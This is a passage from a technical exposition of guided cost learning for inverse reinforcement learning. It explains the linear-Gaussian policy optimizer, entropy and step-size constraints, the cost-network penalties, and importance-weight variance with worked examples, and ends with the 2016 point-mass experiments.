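For step 4, Finn and colleagues needed a method that works with unknown dynamics and very few trials. They adapted one that Levine and Abbeel had developed for hand-written costs in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics* (2014). It trains a linear-Gaussian controller, which chooses each action by applying a linear function to the state and adding Gaussian noise, with a different function and noise distribution at each time step. For the dish task, with 32 state dimensions, seven motor torques and 100 time steps, the controller has about 26,000 adjustable numbers. Its action densities are Gaussian, so q is easy to evaluate for the importance weights.

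The update begins by fitting a model of the dynamics to the latest trajectories. At each time step t, the model predicts the next state as a linear function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise:

x_{t+1} ≈ f_x x_t + f_u u_t + noise.

The coefficients f_x and f_u also vary with t, and the model includes a constant term. The model only has to hold near the current trajectory, though it would describe the robot poorly in general. In simulated peg insertion, the state has 26 dimensions and the action has seven, so each regression has 33 inputs. Five trajectories supply only five data points per time step, far too few to determine the coefficients.

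Levine and Abbeel fill the gap with data from other time steps and earlier iterations. They collect all the triples of state, action and next state and fit a Gaussian mixture model to them, which divides the triples into overlapping clusters. Within each cluster, the dynamics are linear. One cluster might describe the peg moving freely, and another the peg pressing against the table. At each time step, the method finds which clusters the current samples resemble and uses the average of those clusters as a prior for the regression. The regression then only has to adjust a reasonable first guess using the five samples. In their experiments, the prior reduced the number of trajectories needed per iteration by a factor of four to eight.

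The next stage computes a better controller for the fitted model. It replaces the cost near the current trajectory with a quadratic function and works backwards from the last time step, much as Ziebart and colleagues did on their road map. Let V_{t+1}(x) be the lowest cost still to come from state x at time t + 1. The total cost of taking action u in state x at time t is then

Q_t(x, u) = c(x, u) + V_{t+1}(f_x x + f_u u).

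If V_{t+1} and c are quadratic, so is Q_t, and a formula gives the best action. Writing x̂ and û for the state and action on the current trajectory, and using subscripts for derivatives of Q_t at that point, the best action is

u = û + k + K(x − x̂),  with k = −Q_uu⁻¹ Q_u and K = −Q_uu⁻¹ Q_ux.

The vector k changes the planned action, and the matrix K corrects for departures from the planned state. Substituting this action into Q_t gives V_t, which is also quadratic, and the calculation then moves back one time step. This linear-quadratic backward pass stores only the coefficients of a quadratic function at each time step, rather than a value for every state as the road-map calculation did, so 26 state dimensions are manageable.

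There was good evidence that the optimizer worked before guided cost learning used it. Levine and Abbeel tested it in simulation on peg insertion, swimming and a flexible arm with 25 joints, where it found better controllers from fewer samples than earlier policy search methods. On three-dimensional peg insertion it even outperformed a baseline that was given the true dynamics. The baseline differentiates the dynamics, which change abruptly when the peg touches something, whereas the optimizer's regression over several samples averages across the change. Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, then trained a PR2 robot to stack tight-fitting toy blocks and screw caps onto bottles, without demonstrations and with minutes of interaction per skill. These experiments all used a fixed cost, but in guided cost learning the optimizer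 has to follow a cost that keeps changing.

### Why the controller must stay random

A controller that only minimizes its expected cost ends up repeating the single best trajectory. It would then be a poor sampler, because it would provide no information about the rest of Z. Finn and colleagues therefore change the objective to

minimize over q:  E_q[c(τ)] − H(q),

where H(q) = −E_q[log q(τ)] is the entropy of the trajectory distribution. The entropy term rewards the controller for spreading its trajectories out.

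The best distribution for this objective is the model itself. Under the model p, the cost c(τ) equals −log p(τ) − log Z, so the objective becomes

E_q[c(τ)] − H(q) = E_q[log q(τ) − log p(τ)] − log Z = D_KL(q ‖ p) − log Z.

Since log Z does not depend on q, the minimum is where the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero. There q(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z, the ideal sampling distribution for estimating Z. The three trajectories from the background section, with costs of 0, 1 and 2, confirm the result:

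| Sampler | Mean cost | Entropy | Mean cost minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 1.000 | 1.099 | −0.099 |
| Proportional to exp(−c) | 0.425 | 0.832 | −0.408 |

The value in the last row is −log Z. The uniform sampler scores worse because it draws high-cost trajectories too often, and the sampler that always picks A scores worse because its entropy is zero.

The backward pass can handle this objective with almost no extra computation. For a quadratic cost and linear dynamics, the solution has the same mean action as before, and its noise has covariance Q_uu⁻¹. For a single action with cost c(u) = ½k(u − m)², Q_uu is k, so the best controller draws u from a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1/k, whose density is proportional to exp(−c(u)). The standard deviation is 0.5 when k = 4 and 0.1 when k = 100, so the controller's actions vary less when deviations from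 m raise the cost more steeply.

Levine and Abbeel had used the entropy objective only as an intermediate step towards minimizing expected cost. Finn and colleagues kept it as the final objective and used a simulated point mass to test what happens without it.

However, the controller can match the model only if exp(−c) is roughly Gaussian. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right at the same cost. A Gaussian around one path would miss the other, and one wide enough to include both would put most of its trajectories into the obstacle. Minimizing D_KL(q ‖ p) favours choosing one side, a tendency that *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* calls mode-seeking. The samples would then account for only about half of Z, however long the policy search ran on that cost.

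### Limiting each step while the cost changes

The fitted dynamics are accurate only near the trajectories that produced them. Left alone, the backward pass may propose a controller that looks excellent under the linear model and sends the real arm somewhere quite different. Levine and Abbeel therefore require the new trajectory distribution q to stay close to the previous one, q̂:

D_KL(q ‖ q̂) ≤ ε.

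To enforce the limit, they add the divergence to the objective with a multiplier η and adjust η until the limit holds. If the entropy term is also present, collecting terms shows that the solution is

q(τ) ∝ exp(−c(τ) / (1 + η)) · q̂(τ)^{η/(1+η)}.

This distribution equals the model's when η is zero and approaches the old controller's as η grows. For the three trajectories, starting from a uniform sampler with η = 1, one step gives probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, about halfway to the model's 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log density of a linear-Gaussian controller is quadratic in the state and action, so the same backward pass can compute the step with a modified cost. Levine and colleagues report that a line search finds a suitable η in three to five passes. These passes do not require the robot to move.

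The limit on each step has a second use in guided cost learning. Early in training, the cost function is a poor guess, and a controller that fully optimized it might go far off course. The limit restricts how much the controller can change before the next update corrects the cost function.

Choosing ε is a compromise between speed and safety. Levine and colleagues adapt it by checking how well the fitted dynamics predicted the last improvement. Let ℓ_old be the expected cost of the previous controller, ℓ_pred the cost that the old dynamics model predicted for the new controller, and ℓ_new the cost estimated after running it and refitting the dynamics. They assume that the predicted improvement grows in proportion to ε and that the error due to the dynamics model grows with ε². The step that would have been best is then

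ε′ = ½ ε (ℓ_pred − ℓ_old) / (ℓ_pred − ℓ_new).

Suppose the old controller had a cost of 100 and the model predicted a cost of 90 for the new one. If the new controller's actual cost is 95, it has achieved half of the predicted improvement, and the rule leaves ε unchanged. If the actual cost is 92, the model was quite accurate, and the rule multiplies ε by 2.5. If it is 98, the rule multiplies ε by 0.625.

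This comparison can be misleading because the cost network changes between the prediction and the next controller update, which tends to raise the cost of recent samples. The trajectories that cost 92 under the old function might cost 110 under the new one. The rule would then cut ε to a quarter, even though the dynamics model had predicted accurately. Even adding a constant to the cost, which leaves the maximum-entropy model unchanged, would alter the step size. Finn and colleagues avoid this by measuring both the predicted and the actual improvement with the preceding cost function, since the controller update was meant to reduce that function.

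### The cost network

The learned cost has the form

c(x, u) = ‖A y + b‖² + w_u ‖u‖²,  with y = f(x).

Here f is a neural network that turns the state into a list of features y. The matrix A and the vector b combine the features, and the result is squared so that no state has a negative cost. The second term penalizes large torques with a fixed weight w_u. Training adjusts A, b and the weights inside f, so the part of the cost that depends on the action is not learned.

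In the simulated tasks, f had two hidden layers of 24 to 52 units, each computing max(z, 0) for its input z. The whole cost function had about 3,000 parameters for a two-dimensional navigation task and 16,000 for peg insertion. A reviewer for ICML objected to the word "deep" in the paper's title, since results from networks this small don't show whether the gradient would work for larger ones. For the pouring task, Finn and colleagues first compressed the camera images into a few feature points with a separately trained network. They also tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, but the problem was too underdetermined.

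The designer still had to choose the network's inputs. For the dish task, these were the positions and velocities of three points on the gripper, relative to the target. The joint angles were part of the robot's state but were not included, so the cost could specify where the plate should go and how fast it should move, but not how the elbow should be positioned.

The squared form also suits the policy step. As long as no hidden unit switches between zero and a positive value, y is a linear function of the state, so ‖A y + b‖² is exactly quadratic and never curves downwards. Levine and Abbeel warn that downward curvature can make Q_uu⁻¹ useless as a covariance, in which case they must increase η and take a smaller step. This problem doesn't arise under the linear dynamics model if the cost never curves downwards in the state and the torque penalty is positive.

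Training starts from a network that passes the state through almost unchanged. A unit that computes max(z, 0) replaces negative numbers with 0, so the first layer contains two copies of each state variable, one with its sign reversed. An input of −3 becomes 0 and 3, and subtracting the second number from the first recovers −3. The later layers start as identity matrices. The initial cost is therefore close to a quadratic function of the state, and training adds complexity only where fitting the data requires it. Finn and colleagues report that this initialization helped the learned cost generalize.

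### Two penalties on the shape of the cost

With thousands of parameters and 20 to 40 demonstrations, many cost functions separate the demonstrations from the samples equally well. Earlier methods constrained the fit by penalizing large weights. That makes sense when each weight multiplies one feature, but in a neural network some weights affect the cost far more than others, so their size is a poor measure of how complicated the cost is. Finn and colleagues instead penalize the way the cost changes along a trajectory.

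Their first penalty applies to demonstrations and background samples alike, and it encourages the cost to change at a locally constant rate:

g_lcr(τ) = Σ_t [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]².

Each term compares one change in cost with the change just before it. A trajectory whose costs are 10, 8, 6 and 4 has a penalty of zero. If the costs are 10, 8, 8 and 4, the changes are −2, 0 and −4, and the penalty is 2² + 4² = 20, even though the first and last costs are the same. Rapid ups and downs are often a sign of overfitting. They make the cost harder to optimize later and would also make the quadratic approximation in the policy step less reliable. The penalty also discourages jumps where the cost ought to jump, for example at the moment of a collision, but Finn and colleagues found that slowly changing costs were adequate for all the behaviours they tried.

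The second penalty applies only to the demonstrations and is meant to make their cost fall at every step:

g_mono(τ) = Σ_t [max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1)]².

The printed formula does not quite match this aim. It is zero unless the cost rises by more than 1 in a single step, so a demonstration whose cost rose by 0.5 every step would incur no penalty. Finn and colleagues write that the term encourages a strict decrease. It would do so if the last sign were a plus, because the cost would then have to fall by at least 1 per step to avoid the penalty. The minus sign may therefore be a misprint, and anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two versions.

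A falling cost is a reasonable assumption for tasks that reach a final condition once, such as inserting a peg or placing a plate in a rack. The demonstration need not head straight for the goal. In the pouring task, the robot has to carry the cup upright and then tip it, and a non-linear cost can fall during both stages. The assumption fails for repetitive behaviour such as walking, because a steady gait keeps returning to the same joint angles and velocities, and a cost that depends only on those cannot be lower on every return. The locally constant rate is a weaker assumption because it does not require progress towards a goal. One ICML reviewer singled out the two penalties as useful for other IRL algorithms, since neither depends on how Z is estimated.

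## The variance of the importance weights

Every cost update in guided cost learning uses an estimate of Z from a small pool of trajectories, often about a hundred. The error of that estimate depends on how closely the sampling distribution q matches the model p. Small mismatches at each time step multiply along a trajectory, so q can be close to p at every step and still give a useless estimate.

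### Variance and bias

Let r(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ) be the normalized weight, which is the importance weight w(τ) divided by Z. If q covers the model, the mean of r under q is 1. For M independent draws from q, the estimate Ẑ = (1/M) Σⱼ wⱼ has variance

Var(Ẑ) = (1/M) (E_q[w²] − Z²) = (Z²/M) (R − 1),  with R = E_q[r²].

The typical relative error is therefore √((R − 1)/M). In the example with three trajectories, the uniform sampler has R = 1.53, so the error is about 36 per cent with four draws and about 7 per cent with a hundred.

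R is at least 1, because the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean. It equals 1 only if r is the same for every trajectory, which requires q(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z. The variance of Ẑ is then zero. Llorente and Martino (2025) reach the same optimum in *Optimality in importance sampling*, a survey of the best sampling distributions for different purposes. They also show that R − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between p and q, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

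For a fixed cost, Ẑ is unbiased, so it averages to Z however few samples there are. But the loss contains log Ẑ, and the logarithm penalizes low estimates more than it rewards high ones. An estimate 50 per cent too low reduces the logarithm by 0.69, while one 50 per cent too high raises it by only 0.41. Jensen's inequality makes this general: E[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z. For large M the shortfall is about (R − 1)/(2M), and for a single draw it is exactly D_KL(q ‖ p):

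E_q[log w] = log Z − D_KL(q ‖ p).

With one draw from the uniform sampler, the average of log Ẑ is 0.099, while the true log Z is 0.408. The right-hand side of the formula is the negative of the controller's objective, E_q[c] − H(q), so each improvement in the controller also reduces this bias.

The sampled loss is thus too low on average, and the shortfall is larger when the samples are poorly suited to the current cost. An optimizer can therefore lower the sampled loss without improving the fit, by moving the model's probability to regions that the samples miss.

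The gradient has a different bias, which comes from the self-normalized estimate. With a single draw, the weight cancels, and the estimate is the value for whichever trajectory q produced. On average it equals the mean under q instead of the mean under p. For example, the uniform sampler's estimate of the probability of trajectory A averages 0.333 with one draw and 0.469 with two, while the true value is 0.665. Small batches therefore bias the gradient towards the one obtained by using q in place of p. The estimate is still consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as M grows.

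Llorente and Martino give the approximate variance of the self-normalized estimate of I = E_p[h] as (1/M) E_q[r² (h − I)²]. The sampler that minimizes this variance is proportional to |h(τ) − I| p(τ), which differs from p. For estimating the probability of A, it draws the three trajectories with probabilities 0.500, 0.366 and 0.134. The variance per draw is then 0.198, compared with 0.223 when sampling from p. No sampler can reduce the variance to zero unless h is constant.

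For a cost network, whose gradient has thousands of components, the corresponding optimal q is proportional to p(τ) times the length of the vector ∇c(τ) − E_p[∇c]. It gives more weight to trajectories whose cost gradient is far from the mean. Guided cost learning instead trains q to match p, which is ideal for estimating Z but only approximately right for the gradient. The small difference in the example suggests that this choice adds little variance, and the alternative is hard to use because it depends on E_p[∇c], the average being estimated.

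### A Gaussian example over 100 steps

Suppose that a trajectory consists of 100 independent numbers, one per time step, and that each has a standard normal distribution under the model. R is then the product of 100 equal factors. If the sampler has the right spread but its mean is off by μ, each factor is exp(μ²). If it has the right mean but a standard deviation of σ, each factor is

σ² / √(2σ² − 1),  provided that σ² > ½.

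For a smaller σ, the squared weights grow faster in the tails than the sampler's density shrinks, and R is infinite.

| Sampler at each step | Factor per step | R over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean off by 0.3 standard deviations | 1.094 | 8,100 |
| 10 per cent too wide | 1.015 | 4.6 |
| 20 per cent too wide | 1.050 | 134 |
| 20 per cent too narrow | 1.209 | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| 30 per cent too narrow | infinite | infinite |

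At each step, the shifted sampler's distribution overlaps the target by 88 per cent. Over 100 steps, however, 10,000 draws would still leave a relative error of 90 per cent in the estimate of Z, and reducing the error to 10 per cent would take about 810,000 draws. Steps on a real robot are not independent, but the controller's action densities still multiply along the trajectory, so small mismatches compound in much the same way. The growth of the weights' variance with trajectory length later motivated methods that classify single steps instead of whole trajectories.

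The table also shows that too little spread is far more harmful than too much. A sampler that is too wide draws some trajectories that the model would rarely produce, but their small weights do no harm. A sampler that is too narrow rarely draws some trajectories that the model would produce fairly often. When such a trajectory appears, its weight is enormous, and when none appears, the estimate is too low.

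Guided cost learning therefore needs the entropy term in the controller's objective. Without it, the controller would keep narrowing, and the limit on each policy step, D_KL(q ‖ q̂) ≤ ε, would only slow the narrowing. With ε = 1 for the whole trajectory, the controller in the example could narrow by about 10 per cent each round. If it began at the right width, four rounds would take it below 71 per cent of that width, where R becomes infinite. In the point-mass test of 2016, a controller trained without the entropy term ended up with no spread.

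### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that the variance often asks for far more samples than necessary. A few gigantic weights can dominate R even if they are so rare, and account for so little of Z, that missing them hardly matters. They show that in many settings the required number of samples is roughly

exp(D_KL(p ‖ q)),  where D_KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[log r].

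For the sampler whose mean is off by 0.3, the divergence is 100 × 0.3²/2 = 4.5, and exp(4.5) is about 90. The mean squared normalized weight is the square of this, about 8,100.

But 90 samples would not give a good estimate in this example. The theorem gives the required number only up to a factor that depends on how much log r varies under the model. If log r typically varies by s, then exp(D_KL + O(s)) samples are enough and exp(D_KL − O(s)) are too few. Here s is 3, and changing the exponent by s in either direction gives a range from about 4 to about 1,800 samples.

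Half of the model's probability belongs to trajectories with a normalized weight above 90. The sampler produces one of these about once in 740 draws, so a sample of 90 contains none of them about 89 per cent of the time. When this happens, the estimate averages only half the true value of Z.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, make the threshold exact. They study estimates of rare-event probabilities, which reduce to Ẑ/Z when the event includes every possible outcome. As the problems in a sequence get harder, this ratio converges to 1 if and only if r(τ)/M becomes negligible for a trajectory τ drawn from the model. In the Gaussian example, the probability that r exceeds M under the model is 50 per cent for M = 90, 6.7 per cent for M = 8,100 and 0.1 per cent for M = 810,000, so a usable estimate needs thousands of samples.

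The advantage of the divergence criterion grows with trajectory length. Over 400 steps, it gives exp(18) trials, about 66 million, while R is exp(36), about 4 × 10¹⁵. A robot can't run either number of trials, so the practical remedy is to improve the sampler.

The divergence is also useful when R is infinite. For the sampler that is 30 per cent too narrow, D_KL(p ‖ q) is 16.4, which corresponds to about 13 million samples. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) explains that when R is infinite, the mean squared error is also infinite, but the average absolute error may still be moderate if the sample is large enough.

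In *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, Block and Shetty (2026) ask how many samples are needed to estimate Z to within a chosen fraction ε of its value. (This ε is unrelated to the limit on the policy step.) Their answer replaces R = E_p[r] with the integrated coverage, which is the average of the capped weight min(r, B) under the model and is finite for every cap B. Once B is large enough that the integrated coverage divided by B falls to about ε, roughly B/ε samples suffice. They also construct problems in which no estimator can succeed with substantially fewer.

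This general result gives different sample sizes depending on what one knows about the mismatch:

| What is known to be bounded | Samples sufficient for relative error ε |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance | No finite number in general |
| D_KL(p ‖ q) | About exp(constant × D_KL / ε) / ε |
| Chi-squared divergence, R − 1 | About (R − 1) / ε² |

The middle row gives a much larger sample size than the exp(D_KL) rule because it covers the worst distributions with a given divergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis get the smaller number when log r stays close to its mean, so a small Kullback–Leibler divergence alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of Z. In the Gaussian example R is finite, so the last row applies and again gives 810,000 samples for an error of 10 per cent.

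To reach these rates with high confidence, Block and Shetty split the samples into groups, average the weights in each group and take the median of the averages. This protects the estimate against a single extreme weight, whereas guided cost learning uses an ordinary mean. They also prove that drawing an approximate sample from p can take far fewer draws than estimating Z. If the normalized weights have a fixed upper limit, the number of draws needed grows with log(1/ε) for a sample and with 1/ε² for Z. The gradient is an average under p, so such samples could be used to estimate it, but an accurate estimate would still take many of them.

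### Why bad weights are hard to detect

R can't be reliably computed from the samples, because a sampler that misses the important trajectories also misses their weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this by using tosses of a fair coin to estimate a normalizing constant for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for sample sizes up to a million, falsely suggesting that the estimate had converged. They also prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimated standard deviation will probably have fallen below it, however different the two distributions are.

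The effective sample size can mislead in a similar way. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes its link to the chi-squared divergence, which makes the effective size about M/R for a large sample. A hundred draws from the shifted Gaussian sampler are therefore equivalent to about 0.012 of a draw from the model. But the usual formula never gives a value below 1, and it often gives a larger one because the hundred draws are unlikely to include the largest weights.

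Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated sets of samples, and accepting a sample size if this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. Guided cost learning already computes the shares, since they are the normalized weights w̄ⱼ in the gradient. However, the largest of M shares is at least 1/M, so a pool of fewer than 100 trajectories would fail this test even with a perfect sampler. Collecting repeated sets would also multiply the number of robot trials.

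The test can also pass when it should fail. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, the target puts about half its probability on a single point that the sampler rarely draws. Until that point appears, all the weights are equal and the largest share is small. The test could miss the same problem if a controller always passed an obstacle on the left but the model gave both sides equal probability.

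### The controller minimizes the opposite divergence

The required sample size depends on D_KL(p ‖ q), an average under the model. The controller's objective instead minimizes D_KL(q ‖ p), an average under the controller. Both are zero when q equals p, but they rank imperfect samplers differently:

| Sampler at each step | D_KL(p ‖ q) | exp(D_KL(p ‖ q)) | D_KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean off by 0.3 | 4.5 | 90 | 4.5 |
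| 10 per cent too wide | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 per cent too wide | 3.0 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 20 per cent too narrow | 5.8 | 334 | 4.3 |
| 30 per cent too narrow | 16.4 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 10.2 |

A controller that is 20 per cent too narrow does only slightly worse on its objective than one that is 20 per cent too wide, but its R is over a million times larger. The difference is greatest when the controller misses a whole group of trajectories. For the controller that only passes the obstacle on the left, D_KL(q ‖ p) is log 2, or 0.69, but D_KL(p ‖ q) is infinite because half of the model's trajectories cannot appear in the sample.

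Chatterjee and Diaconis propose choosing the sampler that minimizes D_KL(p ‖ q), and Beh and colleagues note that this idea underlies the established cross-entropy method. A Gaussian controller chosen this way would spread across both sides of the obstacle. But minimizing D_KL(p ‖ q) requires averages under p, which the samples were supposed to provide. Importance weights could be used to estimate those averages, but they would be least reliable early in training. The controller's own objective needs only trajectories from q, which the robot can produce by running the controller.

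### Reusing old samples with a fusion distribution

Keeping the trajectories from earlier controllers increases M without further robot trials. However, if each trajectory is weighted using the density of the controller that produced it, which is the simplest approach, one badly matched controller can ruin the estimate for the whole pool. For example, if half the samples come from the sampler that is 10 per cent too wide and half from the one that is 20 per cent too narrow, the mean squared normalized weight is about 9 × 10⁷.

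Finn and colleagues instead divide by the average density of all k controllers, which they call a fusion distribution:

zⱼ = [(1/k) Σ_κ q_κ(τⱼ)]⁻¹,  Ẑ = (1/M) Σⱼ zⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)).

A trajectory can then receive a very large weight only if every controller was unlikely to produce it. The average density is at least 1/k times the density of any one controller, so no weight is more than k times the weight that controller alone would give. Since R is also the average of p/q under the model, the R of the pool is at most k times the R of the best controller. In the example with two samplers, pooling reduces R from 9 × 10⁷ to at most 9.2.

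This weighting is called the balance heuristic in statistics and computer graphics, and it is one of the methods known as multiple importance sampling. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) gives a similar guarantee that, with J samplers, the variance is at most J times that of the best sampler alone. Suppose that 20 controllers have each supplied five trajectories and that only the newest controller matches the model. R is at most 20, so by the M/R rule the 100 trajectories are equivalent to at least about five draws from the model. Keeping the old trajectories therefore does little harm even in this unfavourable case, and it helps when earlier controllers cover something the newest one misses.

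The balance heuristic has a disadvantage when one sampler is much better than the rest, because it averages that sampler's samples with poorer ones. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* mentions an alternative, the power heuristic, which raises the densities to a power such as 2, giving more influence to the sampler most likely to have produced each trajectory. Guided cost learning uses the plain average, although its later controllers should usually be better.

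Taking a fixed number of trajectories from each controller also reduces the variance. *Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling* (2019) reports that this gives lower variance than choosing a sampler at random for each draw. Guided cost learning runs each controller the same number of times, so its full pool has this benefit. The random batches in Algorithm 2 lose some of it, because a batch may contain many trajectories from one controller and none from another.

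The standard proof that such an estimate is unbiased doesn't strictly apply here, because it assumes that the samplers are fixed in advance. In guided cost learning, each controller depends on the trajectories of earlier ones, and its density is then used to compute the weights of those same trajectories. The cost also depends on the samples, since Algorithm 2 updates it many times on the same pool. Even if the estimate is unbiased for every fixed cost, it may be far too low for the cost that minimizes the sampled loss.

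The limit on the policy step keeps the divergence D_KL(q ‖ q̂) between the new controller (the target) and the old one (the sampler) to at most ε. The rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore suggests that a modest number of old trajectories can represent the new controller. With ε = 1 in the Gaussian example, the mean can move by 0.14 standard deviations at every step, and R between the two controllers is then only 7.4. But the limit doesn't apply to the cost. If many cost updates between robot trials move the model a long way, the whole pool of trajectories may lie where the model now puts little probability, and the controller needs several rounds to catch up.

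### Adding the demonstrations to the background samples

The most serious failure of the sampled loss occurs when low-cost trajectories are missing from the background set. Suppose there is one demonstration with cost 0 and one background sample with cost K, and that the sample's density is 1. The sampled loss is

L = 0 + log exp(−K) = −K.

Raising K lowers the loss without limit because the estimate of Z approaches zero, even though the demonstration is a trajectory with a cost of 0 and should contribute to Z. With exact integration and a reasonably smooth cost, the demonstration and nearby trajectories would keep Z from approaching zero. Finn and colleagues frequently saw the loss become unbounded with small batches.

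Algorithm 2 prevents this by adding the demonstrations to the background samples. If the demonstration in the example also has density 1, the loss becomes

L = 0 + log [(1 + exp(−K)) / 2],

which cannot fall below −log 2, or −0.693. The gradient shows how the remedy works. Without it, the training signal always pulls the demonstration's cost down and pushes the sample's cost up with full strength. With it, the demonstration also receives an upward push equal to its normalized weight. At K = 0 this push is 0.5, which cancels half of the downward pull. At K = 5 it is 0.993, so almost nothing is left and the costs nearly stop moving.

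The same protection holds for N demonstrations and M background samples. Dropping the background terms from Ẑ can only lower it, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The demonstrations' costs then cancel, which leaves

L ≥ log [N / (N + M)] + (1/N) Σᵢ log zᵢ,

where zᵢ is one divided by the density assigned to demonstration i. The right-hand side does not depend on the cost, so no change to the network can push the loss below it.

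Demonstrations are also good background samples because, if training succeeds, the model p comes to resemble the distribution that produced the expert's trajectories. The demonstrations are then close to draws from the ideal sampler. However, computing their importance weights requires their density under the distribution that produced them, which is unknown when a human demonstrates by moving the robot's arm.

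Finn and colleagues approximate it by assuming that all the demonstrations come from one Gaussian distribution over trajectories, whose mean and variance they compute from the data. To see what an error in this density does, let q̄ be the true average density of the pool and q̃ the one used in the weights. With unlimited data and a fully flexible cost, the fit converges to

learned cost = correct cost + log [q̄(τ) / q̃(τ)] + constant.

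Where the assumed density is too high, the weights are too small and the learned cost is too low, and the opposite happens where the density is too low. Unlike the variance, this error does not shrink as the robot collects more trajectories from the same mixture of sources.

With few demonstrations, the fitted density tends to be too high at the demonstrations, because the Gaussian also fits their random variation. Suppose that the expert's trajectories consist of 100 independent standard normal numbers, and that one fits a mean and variance at each step to 20 demonstrations. The fit then overstates the demonstrations' log density by about 5.2 on average, so their weights are too small by a factor of about 190. This weakens the upward push on the demonstrations' costs that was meant to balance the downward pull. Real trajectories have many more dimensions. In simulated peg insertion, the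 states and actions over 100 steps comprise 3,300 numbers, and 20 demonstrations cannot determine their full covariance matrix, so any practical fit has to make simplifying assumptions, such as ignoring the correlations between time steps.

The Gaussian shape causes a different error if the expert has more than one way of doing the task. Suppose that as the demonstrations pass an obstacle, half are clustered around position −1 and half around +1, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted Gaussian has its mean at 0, inside the obstacle, and a standard deviation of about 1. At the positions the expert used, its density is about eight times too low, so these trajectories get too much weight and their learned cost is too high by up to 2.1. At the obstacle, the fitted density is far too high, so trajectories in which an earlier controller hit the obstacle get too little weight,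 and the learned cost of a collision is too low.

The weights also depend on the share given to the demonstrations. The formula for zⱼ counts every distribution equally, which is correct only if each supplied the same number of samples. If 20 controllers provide five trajectories each and the expert provides 25, the expert's share of the pool is 20 per cent, but an equal average over the 21 distributions gives it 4.8 per cent. Weights near the demonstrations would be about four times too large. Weighting each density by its share of the samples corrects this without further information. Errors in the assumed shape of the expert's distribution are harder to correct. Finn and colleagues found the Gaussian approximation accurate enough in their point-mass test, but the demonstrations there came from linear-Gaussian distributions, which favours the approximation.

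## The 2016 experiments in simulation and on a real robot

Finn and colleagues tested whether the importance weights and the entropy term recover the right distribution on a problem whose answer they knew. They simulated a point mass, described by its position and velocity, and drew 40 demonstrations from four linear-Gaussian distributions over trajectories to the origin, each with a different starting position. They then ran guided cost learning on the demonstrations and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectories it produced and the true distribution.

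| Version of the algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| True densities for the demonstrations | Divergence of 230.66 over 100 steps, with mean and variance close to the truth |
| Estimated densities for the demonstrations | Divergence of 272.71 over 100 steps |
| No importance weights | Similar mean, variance much too large |
| No entropy term | Similar mean, variance of zero |

Only the second version matters in practice, because nobody knows the density of human demonstrations. Estimating it raised the divergence by 18 per cent, which Finn and colleagues regard as a very small loss.

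The unweighted fit explains the excess variance in the third version. It adds log q(τ) to the learned cost, so training pushes the controller towards a distribution proportional to p(τ)/q(τ), which favours trajectories it has been producing too rarely. If the alternation converges, q must be proportional to p/q, and therefore to the square root of p. Taking the square root of a Gaussian density doubles its variance. This derivation is not in the 2016 paper. It assumes that all the background samples come from the latest controller, so the exact factor in the experiment may have been different.

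### What the divergence implies for the estimate of Z

A divergence of 230.66 is large. In the earlier Gaussian example, a sampler whose mean was off by 0.3 standard deviations at each of 100 steps had a divergence of 4.5. For the divergence to reach 230.66, the mean would have to be off by 2.1 standard deviations at every step.

Finn and colleagues do not convert their figure into a sample size, so the following calculation is not theirs. If the figure were the divergence in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, an accurate estimate of Z would need about exp(230.66) trajectories, or roughly 10¹⁰⁰. With estimated densities for the demonstrations, the number would be about 10¹¹⁸. The robot experiments used at most 150 trajectories for each fit.

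However, the rule uses D_KL(p ‖ q), an average under the target p. The 2016 paper gives the divergence from the method's trajectories to the true distribution, which probably means D_KL(q ‖ p). The two are equal if the only error is a shift of the mean, but otherwise they can be very different. Suppose each step is a single Gaussian number, and the sampler has the right mean but the same error in spread at every step. If the sampler is too wide, a D_KL(q ‖ p) of 230.66 corresponds to a D_KL(p ‖ q) of about 58, which still requires about 10²⁵ trajectories. If it is too narrow, the same D_KL(q ‖ p) corresponds to a D_KL(p ‖ q) of about 13,000. If the whole mismatch were excess width at a single step, D_KL(p ‖ q) would be below 3, and a few dozen trajectories might be enough.

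The phrase "summed over 100 timesteps" is also ambiguous. The divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories is a sum of one term per step, and 230.66 may be that sum. It may instead be the sum of the divergences between the state-action distributions at each step, computed separately. This second sum counts a lasting error, such as a path that runs slightly to one side, again at every step, so the divergence between whole trajectories could be as low as 2.3, the average per step.

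Finn and colleagues compared the controller with the distribution that produced the demonstrations. The accuracy of the partition function estimate Ẑ depends on how well the samples match the model's distribution under the learned cost, which may differ from the demonstrations' distribution.

The published number therefore doesn't show how many samples the method needed, and it is not evidence that Ẑ was accurate. The controller could still reach about the right mean and spread, because the updates can change the cost function in a useful direction even when log Ẑ is far from log Z.

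### Three simulated tasks
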